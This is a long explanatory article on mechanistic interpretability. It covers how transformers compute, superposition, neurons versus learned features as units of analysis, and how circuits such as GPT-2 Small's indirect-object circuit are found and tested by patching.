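# Recurring circuit patterns in neural networks and how they are built into accounts of model reasoning

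## What circuits and motifs are, and what a higher-level account adds

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part affects the next. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, researchers have to infer the network's method from the weights and from its activations, the values its parts take on as it processes an input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

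Much of the work consists of finding circuits, which are small groups of connected parts responsible for one particular behaviour. Some wiring patterns recur across many circuits, and researchers call these motifs. Assembling circuits and motifs into an account of how a model reasons is more ambitious, and it needs much more evidence than finding them.

### How a transformer computes

Most of the models in question are transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position it predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which is best thought of as a running total, one for each position in the text. Every layer takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the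 result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer *n* is

stream after layer *n* = token vector + (attention output + MLP output of layer 1) + … + (attention output + MLP output of layer *n*)

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it, and the stream itself does no processing.

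Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses them to take a weighted mix of what those positions' streams contain, and adds the mix to the current position's stream. Different matrices determine where a head draws information from and what it copies, so an analyst can study the two separately.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return it to the stream's size. The entries of the vector between the two matrices are the neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher score means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next.

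Ablation means removing a unit's contribution, which is easy because all contributions are added into one sum. A unit is whatever part the analysis treats as a single node, which may be a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or one of the learned features described below. The analyst replaces the unit's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, then runs the rest of the network and checks how the logits change.

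### Features and superposition

The obvious way to interpret a network is to look at its neurons, and sometimes this works. In *Zoom In*, an essay based mostly on the image classifier InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described neurons that respond to curves at a particular orientation. They also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When they generated images to excite this neuron as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that the three had in common. They call such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret, because the weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships.

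Researchers usually talk about features, which are directions in the network's activations that stand for recognisable properties of the input or output. A direction can be a single neuron or a weighted combination of many. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write a set of activations as *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where each *W* is the direction of one feature and each *x* is how strongly that feature is present.

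They acknowledged that they had no good definition of which properties count. "Any function of the input" would include arbitrary mixtures like cat-plus-car. Limiting the term to "anything a human can understand" would exclude properties people haven't discovered yet, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model has learned but chemists don't know about. They settled for properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

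The leading explanation for why features don't line up with neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are *almost* at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like a faint activation of several others. This interference does little harm if each feature is rarely active.

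Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off in a tiny network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When they were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. It is still a hypothesis that large language models do the same. Researchers also disagree about whether they need to look beyond individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features meant to improve on them.

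### Circuits, motifs and universality

*Zoom In* set the terms for most of what followed, with three claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously.
- Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is universality.

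Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative. They modeled them on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of units and the connections between them, that an analyst considers responsible for a given behaviour. In one of the essay's examples, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways spanning three layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. The pathways then join in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. This description is falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. However, it covers only a very small part of one model, a limitation the essay acknowledges.

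Without the dog-specific details, the pattern is "detect the cases separately, then combine them", which could work for anything that comes in two versions. Olah and colleagues repeatedly saw such abstract patterns and called them "circuit motifs", a term from systems biology, where understanding a motif once helps somewhat in understanding every network that contains it. They predicted that studying motifs may matter more in the long run than studying individual circuits, but thought this work should wait until many circuits were well understood.

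*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on the field's long-term goals, distinguishes three things that "recurring" can mean here. A motif is a small pattern that repeats within one network. A structural phenomenon is a large-scale property of a network, such as related neurons gathering in the same branch of a branched architecture. Universality is repetition across separately trained networks. None of these implies the others. For example, a motif could occur fifty times in one model and never in the next, and a curve detector could form once in every vision model without being a motif.

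The evidence for universality was thin in 2020. Curve detectors and one other low-level feature had appeared in four well-known vision architectures, and Olah and colleagues themselves called this anecdotal. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak form of universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns even if they encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the internal representations themselves converge. They find the weak form better supported. It is also the more useful form for studying motifs, since a motif is defined by its wiring and not by which units fill the roles.

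### Why anyone wants larger structure

A large language model has millions of neurons and, if superposition is right, many more features, which is too many to study one by one. Olah quotes a 2021 article in which Voss and colleagues compare circuit research with anatomy. They wrote that circuit research had so far studied "tiny little veins", while the best-known abstractions in anatomy are organs like the heart, or whole organ systems. Do neural networks have similar large-scale structures?

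His main reason for hope is feature families, which are sets of features that differ only in some variable. Curve detectors form a family, with one for each orientation. Some language models appear to have neurons for "token X in language Y", which would make a family with two variables. A model with a vast number of features might still be understandable if they fall into families, just as a large database is understandable if its entries follow a scheme.

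A high-level account goes beyond grouping by proposing a short algorithm, stated in human concepts, as a description of what the network computes. A circuit diagram lists parts and connections for the inputs that someone examined. The algorithm also implies what the model will do on other inputs and what will happen if someone alters an intermediate step. It is shorter than the diagram, but these added predictions give it more ways to be wrong.

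Olah argues against starting with a plausible algorithm and looking for it in the network, because people who search this way find support for mistaken ideas too easily. A large network contains a lot of computation that correlates with almost any sensible hypothesis. For example, an image classifier probably contains a dog-head detector, but the layers just before that detector already contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very accurately. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's activations) will therefore seem to find a dog-head detector in a layer that may not have one. When a claim like this is in doubt, researchers can check it against small circuits, roughly as mathematicians can return to axioms they seldom work from directly.

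This argument is a good reason to check high-level claims against small parts, but it gives less reason to expect that the small parts will combine into a higher-level account. Olah describes his note as extremely speculative, and nearly all of its examples of larger structure come from vision models, because superposition has made such structure harder to find in language models. Starting from the bottom also doesn't remove the original danger. When a researcher gives a group of verified parts a name like "planning", the name is a new hypothesis, and plenty of computation will correlate with that too.

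### Five claims of increasing reach

Published claims tend to be stronger than their methods support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence into observing a correlation, intervening on the network, and establishing what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence of one kind does not justify claims of the next. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of 185 claims used wording that can carry a stronger causal reading than the method supports, or 47% after discounting phrases like "the circuit" that may just be naming conventions. Language models annotated the claims and agreed only moderately with one another. The figure measures how people write, and Joshi and colleagues warn against reading it as a sign that the findings themselves are unreliable.

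For accounts of reasoning it helps to spell out a longer ladder. Here is an invented example. Suppose that a language model is good at closing brackets, so that after `( [ ]` it predicts `)`. A researcher might claim, with increasing reach:

1. This attention head finds the bracket that needs closing.
2. This head and certain other units form the circuit for closing brackets.
3. The same wiring pattern recurs.
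4. The model reasons by keeping track of what is still open.
5. This holds for the whole model.

For the claim about the head, the researcher might first find from its attention weights that, on a thousand prompts, it attends mostly to the correct opening bracket. This is a correlation, but if ablating the head also lowers the logit of the correct closing bracket, then the head affects the behaviour. Neither result explains how the network distinguishes brackets that are still open from those already closed, or what turns `(` into `)`.

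A circuit has to supply those steps, and the evidence for it has to concern the units as a group. Suppose a researcher proposes that an early head marks every opening bracket that already has a partner, a later head finds the most recent unmarked one, and a few MLP neurons convert it to the matching closing bracket. The model should still close brackets when the researcher ablates everything else, and should stop when the researcher ablates only these units. Even if both tests succeed, another set of units might have passed too. As Sheng and Fu (2026) say in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, preserving a behaviour under ablation does not single out one circuit.

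To show that the pattern recurs, a researcher has to look at quotation marks or HTML tags and find other units that fill the same three roles with the same connections between them (a motif), or train a second model and find the bracket circuit there (universality). The researcher also has to decide what counts as the same. Sheng and Fu compared circuits from differently trained versions of one transformer on small logic proofs. The circuits overlapped heavily in their attention heads, but their connections sometimes overlapped little more than chance would produce. The overlap in heads also fell sharply when equally scored heads were selected at random instead of by a fixed rule, so the apparent similarity was partly a result of the selection method.

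Even if the pattern recurs in a dozen places, "keeping track of what is still open" is only one algorithm that fits. A simpler one is to close the latest opening bracket that has no closing bracket *immediately* after it. Both algorithms give `)` on `( [ ]`, but on `( [ { } ]` the first gives `)` and the simpler one gives `]`. Testing the claim about reasoning therefore requires prompts that separate the rival algorithms, which the earlier tests had no reason to include. It also requires an intervention on the intermediate step, because a model could get all these prompts right in some other way. If the researcher erases the "already has a partner" mark from the square bracket in `( [ ]`, the account predicts that the model will close that bracket a second time. If the output doesn't change, that is evidence against the account, even if it predicted the ordinary answers well.

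All of this could succeed while describing only what the model does with brackets. To extend the claim to the whole model, someone would have to show that it handles nested arguments or half-finished plans in the same way, that the units in the circuit don't do something different on text nobody examined, and that parts understood in this way account for most of what the model does. Current coverage is far from that. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, for small groups of neurons that work together, without choosing the behaviours in advance, and found thousands. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of necessity and sufficiency on 10.3% of held-out prompts, and they had to pass only within one layer, not along the whole path from prompt to answer.

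## Choosing the units of analysis: heads, neurons or learned features

Before searching for a circuit, an analyst has to decide what counts as a single node. That choice determines which motifs can appear, because any wiring inside a node stays hidden. In the bracket example, an analyst who treats each MLP block as one node sees the step from `(` to `)` as a single box. With neurons as nodes, the same step might be one neuron per type of bracket, all reading from the same attention head, and the analyst could then look for that fan-out in the circuits that handle quotation marks or HTML tags. But an analyst who looked only at neurons would miss the two heads, which perform most of the computation in that circuit.

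### Whole heads and MLP blocks

Heads and MLP blocks are the coarsest units in common use. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, few enough for an analyst to ablate each one in turn. These units are parts of the network itself, so using them involves no approximation. Heads are also the natural unit for motifs in which one head writes information that determines which tokens a later head attends to.

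An MLP block in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so we learn little about what a block computes by finding that it matters for a task. Two tasks can also use the same block but entirely different neurons within it. Circuits made of coarse units such as whole blocks therefore overlap more easily, which affects later measurements of consistency and specificity.

A single analysis can use more than one kind of unit. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small that together build a rough summary of the surrounding text. Neurons in the MLP read from this summary, and one of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. An analysis limited to heads or to neurons would miss part of this arrangement.

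### Single neurons

Most recent open models, including Llama and Qwen, use a gated type of neuron called SwiGLU. It computes one number, its activation *a*, and adds a multiple of one vector to the residual stream:

*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

contribution to the stream = *a* × *d*

Here *x* is the residual stream at one position, after some rescaling, and *g*, *u* and *d* are weight vectors that stay fixed after training. SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, and close to zero when *z* is very negative. So *g* · *x* works as a gate. Because *u* · *x* can have either sign, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles and often interpret them separately. The neuron always adds a multiple of *d*, and the context determines the size and sign of that multiple.

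Treating individual neurons as units lets us compare the direction a neuron reads from with the direction it writes to. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) measured the cosine between these directions in 12 models. The median was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones, so early neurons tend to strengthen what they detect and late neurons tend to remove it. These patterns are about as small as a motif can be, and an analysis that treats the whole MLP block as one node would miss them.

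Some earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by using the entries of the MLP's *output* vector, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix, and the resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller. They attribute the difference to the nonlinear function acting on each activation separately, which gives single neurons a special status that single entries of the output don't have.

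### Features learned by sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Learned features come from a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *D f* + *b*

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each column of the matrix *D* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise

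loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some newer versions enforce sparsity in other ways. Researchers hope that if a network stores many rarely active features in superposition, minimising the sum of the two terms will recover those features.

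A transcoder is trained with the same two loss terms as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. It can therefore stand in for the block's whole computation. This makes connections between features easier to trace, because each transcoder feature has its own input and output direction, whereas a path from one SAE feature to another across an MLP still runs through all the original neurons.

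Neither kind of reconstruction is perfect. The remainder, *x* − *x̂*, contains whatever the dictionary of features failed to capture, such as features too rare to be worth including and structure that isn't a sum of a few directions. Analysts can add the remainder back as an "error" node, as Arora and colleagues did for their SAE circuits. An error node may account for an important part of the behaviour, but it has no interpretation.

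The remainder can also be large. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer of a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit study needs SAEs in several layers at once, which may degrade the predictions further.

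The SAE's training loss does not reward features for being meaningful or for matching the steps the network takes. With a larger dictionary, one feature for punctuation may split into separate features for commas, colons and full stops. A general feature may also stop firing on cases that a more specific feature already covers, which researchers call absorption. Both effects change the wiring diagram without any change in the model. Ten features feeding into an eleventh could therefore be a real motif or a single property that the SAE has split into ten.

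It is also risky to trust features because they look sensible. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that SAEs, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a dead fish in a brain scanner, in which a standard analysis found responses to social scenes.)

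### Cammarata's case for neurons

Researchers accepted these drawbacks because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and co-wrote *Zoom In*, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

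The cat-and-car neuron from *Zoom In* is one of the cases Cammarata reopened. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of his essay, his team changed how it generated images for the neuron so that they followed the activations of real photographs. The team also looked at what suppresses the neuron, and found that V-shaped outlines excite it, including foxes' faces, the fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat, while round shapes suppress it.

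*Zoom In* had also presented one circuit as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Under the new interpretation, these neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, whether dogs or cars. Cammarata writes that no later neuron recovers the supposed car feature from the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

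Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition. During training, a neuron branches out from what it already detects to new patterns, and then from those to others. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a motif, but it describes how a single neuron develops, not how units are connected.

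The two explanations make different predictions. If superposition is responsible, the features that share a neuron should be more or less arbitrary, because a network could pack unrelated features together in many equally good ways. If recursive generalization is responsible, each feature should be close to something the neuron already detected. The explanations also differ on what should happen when neurons are scarce. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. In a harsher test, he cut one layer of the original design from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons had broad but coherent functions, and one of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten separate curve detectors.

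This is evidence against arbitrary packing in vision models, though that layer may not be the hardest test, because curves and circles are common in photographs. Elhage and colleagues' toy network also stopped sharing dimensions when its features were common. Architecture also affects how many neurons are interpretable. In a version of InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, where early researchers had found almost none. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* had earlier reported a similar result in a language model, where a new activation function substantially raised the share of interpretable neurons.

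Cammarata's main figures for current language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on thresholds. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one function or three depends on how weak an activation the analyst counts.

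It is hard to decide what counts as "related". Some chain of associations connects almost any two things, so finding one after the fact proves little. Watching a neuron acquire its meanings in order during training, as Cammarata has done for some neurons, gives better evidence. It would also help to know how often people find an equally convincing chain between meanings taken at random from different neurons.

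### Measuring the neurons of one model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, replace some of this judgement with measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. When they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts (320 out of 4,096 in each layer) and ablated the rest, the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%.

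To find out what a neuron does, an analyst can trace which earlier neurons drive it on a given occasion and which later neurons use its output, then cluster these subcircuits into modes. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for "Tornado". *NeuronScope* (2026) also splits up a neuron's activations, but by the meaning of the text, so one neuron gets separate explanations for causation and for prepositions. Modes are more useful for studying motifs because they sort activations by the neuron's connections. If a neuron fills different roles in two modes, an analyst can treat it as two nodes.

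AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested whether a judge model could use it. In the detection test, the judge had to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time. Random text is an easy contrast, because the description "French text" would pass even if the neuron fired only on French verbs. The simulation test is harder because the judge has to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron could be undone using these predictions. For strong activations, the predictions undid 73% of the repairable damage.

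Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when they fire strongly, and that descriptions also capture these firings best. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. It is less clear how far the results extend to unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results are based on and suggested trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. Explanations would be most useful for such inputs, since people can already guess what a model will do with ordinary text.

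### How many neurons a prediction needs

A small share of a very large network can still be a lot of neurons. In a reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same 2.9% rise in loss as a budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. Across the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The number rose in all four families of dense models, which have ordinary MLPs and no experts:

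| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

According to the reply, the 7.8% figure also leaves out the shared expert in Goodfire's model, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12% for the same loss. A 2.9% rise in loss may not be small either, since Bushnaq's measure is lost training compute, and even modest increases in loss can amount to a lot of it.

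Some of the apparent cleanness may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

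None of this contradicts the 90% estimate, because the study counted neurons without checking whether people can understand them, though a labelling study is planned. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token, all of them readable. But nobody could read that many descriptions to explain one token, so the neurons would still need to be grouped into larger steps.

Single behaviours need far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents" and the reverse after "The parent". When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the model kept nearly all of this preference. Ablating those 200 instead removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller. With an older method of estimating each unit's influence, neuron circuits had been somewhat larger than SAE circuits,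 so part of the neurons' apparent disadvantage came from the search method.

The gap between 200 and 286,000 is large because the tasks differ. The agreement test involves choosing between two verb forms in simple template sentences, while the larger number covers everything that goes into predicting the next token.

Arora and colleagues also repeated a study in which Anthropic researchers had used a type of transcoder to trace how a model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that the Anthropic researchers had found in a different model, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Of their interventions,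 only changing the "state" group left the top answer the same. On a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

Similar steps appeared in another model and with other units, which is encouraging. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand when the earlier grouping was already known, so the interventions are better evidence than the match.

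### What neurons add to the stream

Most of the evidence against using neurons as units of analysis concerned what makes them fire. In a project for Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They interpreted each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, which estimates which concepts a vector inside the model represents. The J-lens averages how small changes at a given layer affect the model's output over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are very noisy and corrupt the average, which introduces errors into the readings.

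Shone and Dunlap address three objections to neurons:

- **Neurons fire on unrelated inputs.** One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.
- **Representations change from layer to layer.** When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
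- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** This is true, in that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

The answer about unrelated inputs only partly addresses the objection, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. The result about layers is especially useful for finding motifs, because showing that two neurons in different layers fill the same role requires some way to compare what they write.

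Even if neurons are readable, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons across its layers, but they all write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, neurons would be a good basis for studying MLPs, but analysts would still need learned features to read the stream.

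There is also evidence against both units. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* reports that neither neurons nor learned features are both accurate and stable across texts, and proposes a different decomposition. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt designed the vector to do this, so it may not be typical, but it shows that a direction's meaning can change with its strength. This is a problem for labelling an SAE feature or a neuron's output vector with a single concept.

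### Which unit suits which study

Heads are the best choice for studying how information moves between positions, as when a model matches brackets or copies a name from earlier in a text. Neuron circuits can leave out some of this process. Arora and colleagues' attribution method, for example, holds the attention weights fixed, so it can trace what information a head moves but not why the head attends to particular positions.

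For computation inside MLPs, neurons are a sensible default because they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. They also make it easy to compare versions of a model, since the same neurons exist before and after further training, while a sparse autoencoder made for one version may fit the next badly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used such comparisons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. Neurons were less useful for detecting harmful text, where they generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

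Learned features make the most sense for the residual stream and for properties that no small set of neurons captures. Transcoder features are also the usual nodes of attribution graphs. The compute needed to train a dictionary matters less when someone else has already trained one, as Google DeepMind has for Gemma 3, although ready-made neuron descriptions are now also common. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a release covering 8.6 million neurons in nine models.

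Separately trained models are hard to compare with any of these units. Neuron 500 in one model has no special relation to neuron 500 in another, so the analyst has to match neurons by what they do. SAEs make this harder, because two SAEs can learn different features even where the models work the same way. Within one model, the analyst can check a motif by tracing the same behaviour again with different units. If several features converge on one in an SAE circuit, and the underlying neurons show the same convergence, the pattern is less likely to be a product of how the SAE divided the model's activations into features.

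## Finding one circuit and measuring what it explains

Once an analyst has chosen the units, finding a circuit is a process of elimination. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three steps that earlier studies had in common:

1. Choose a behaviour, collect prompts that elicit it, and pick a metric for how strongly the model shows it.
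2. Divide the network into units and connections.
3. Intervene on these one after another, and discard whatever the behaviour doesn't need.

The standard example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out which attention heads produce this answer. Many researchers have since tested their own methods on the same task.

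### Defining the task

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Their main metric was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model preferred the correct name on 99.3% of prompts, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, since a word like "the" could also come next. The logit difference leaves out such words, and anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out.

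Each clean prompt also needs a corrupted version that keeps the sentence structure but removes the information that determines the answer. Wang and colleagues substituted three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no right answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changed only the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

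The choice of partner prompt partly determines which circuit the analyst finds. Here both prompts call for a name, so comparing them can't reveal the units that make the model predict a name rather than another kind of word.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a unit's activation from one run of the model into another. In the most common version, the analyst runs the corrupted prompt and stores all the activations. Then they run the clean prompt, but replace the activation of one unit *u* with its stored value and let the later layers recompute. With *m* for the metric,

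effect of *u* = *m*(clean run) − *m*(clean run with *u* corrupted)

If the patch lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.5, the effect of *u* is 2.

Patching can also restore one clean activation in a corrupted run. Corrupting an activation tests whether the model needs it, while restoring one tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back. The results can differ if, for example, two heads supply the same information. Corrupting one of them may then change nothing, while restoring either may bring back the answer.

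An analyst can also patch a single connection, or edge. Each unit's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the analyst can swap one term of that sum and leave the others alone. Unit *v* then receives the corrupted output of *u*, while all other units receive the normal one. This is more precise but takes a lot of compute. With heads and MLP blocks as units, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and each requires its own run for every pair of prompts.

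### How GPT-2 Small finds the indirect object

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. They looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. For this they used path patching, which changes what a head sends along chosen paths and leaves its other effects alone. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. (The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.)

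| Class of heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went", just after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | Second "John" | Use the record at "went" to obtain the same position |
| S-inhibition | Last word | Collect this information from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
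| Name mover | Last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | Last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Last word | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The proposed algorithm is to find all the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues needed evidence of what each class of heads does, as well as evidence that it matters. The name movers, for example, put 59% of their attention on the correct name. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers fed many names through the matrices that determine a head's output. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

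They also checked what the earlier heads pass on. Altering the position information from the duplicate token and induction heads produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but keeping the positions produced less than 8% of that drop. So the earlier heads pass on the position of the first "John", not the name.

If the model identifies the subject by repetition, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence like "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence was about John. This is good evidence for the account because the original prompts contained no such sentences, although they concede that someone could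 have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

The circuit also leaves out what the MLPs contribute. It consists only of attention heads, and the MLPs keep running normally. Ablating any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together destroyed the behaviour.

### Backup heads

To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all the known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to supply the name. The researchers added the eight strongest of these to the circuit as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, and the other four had done various other things. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

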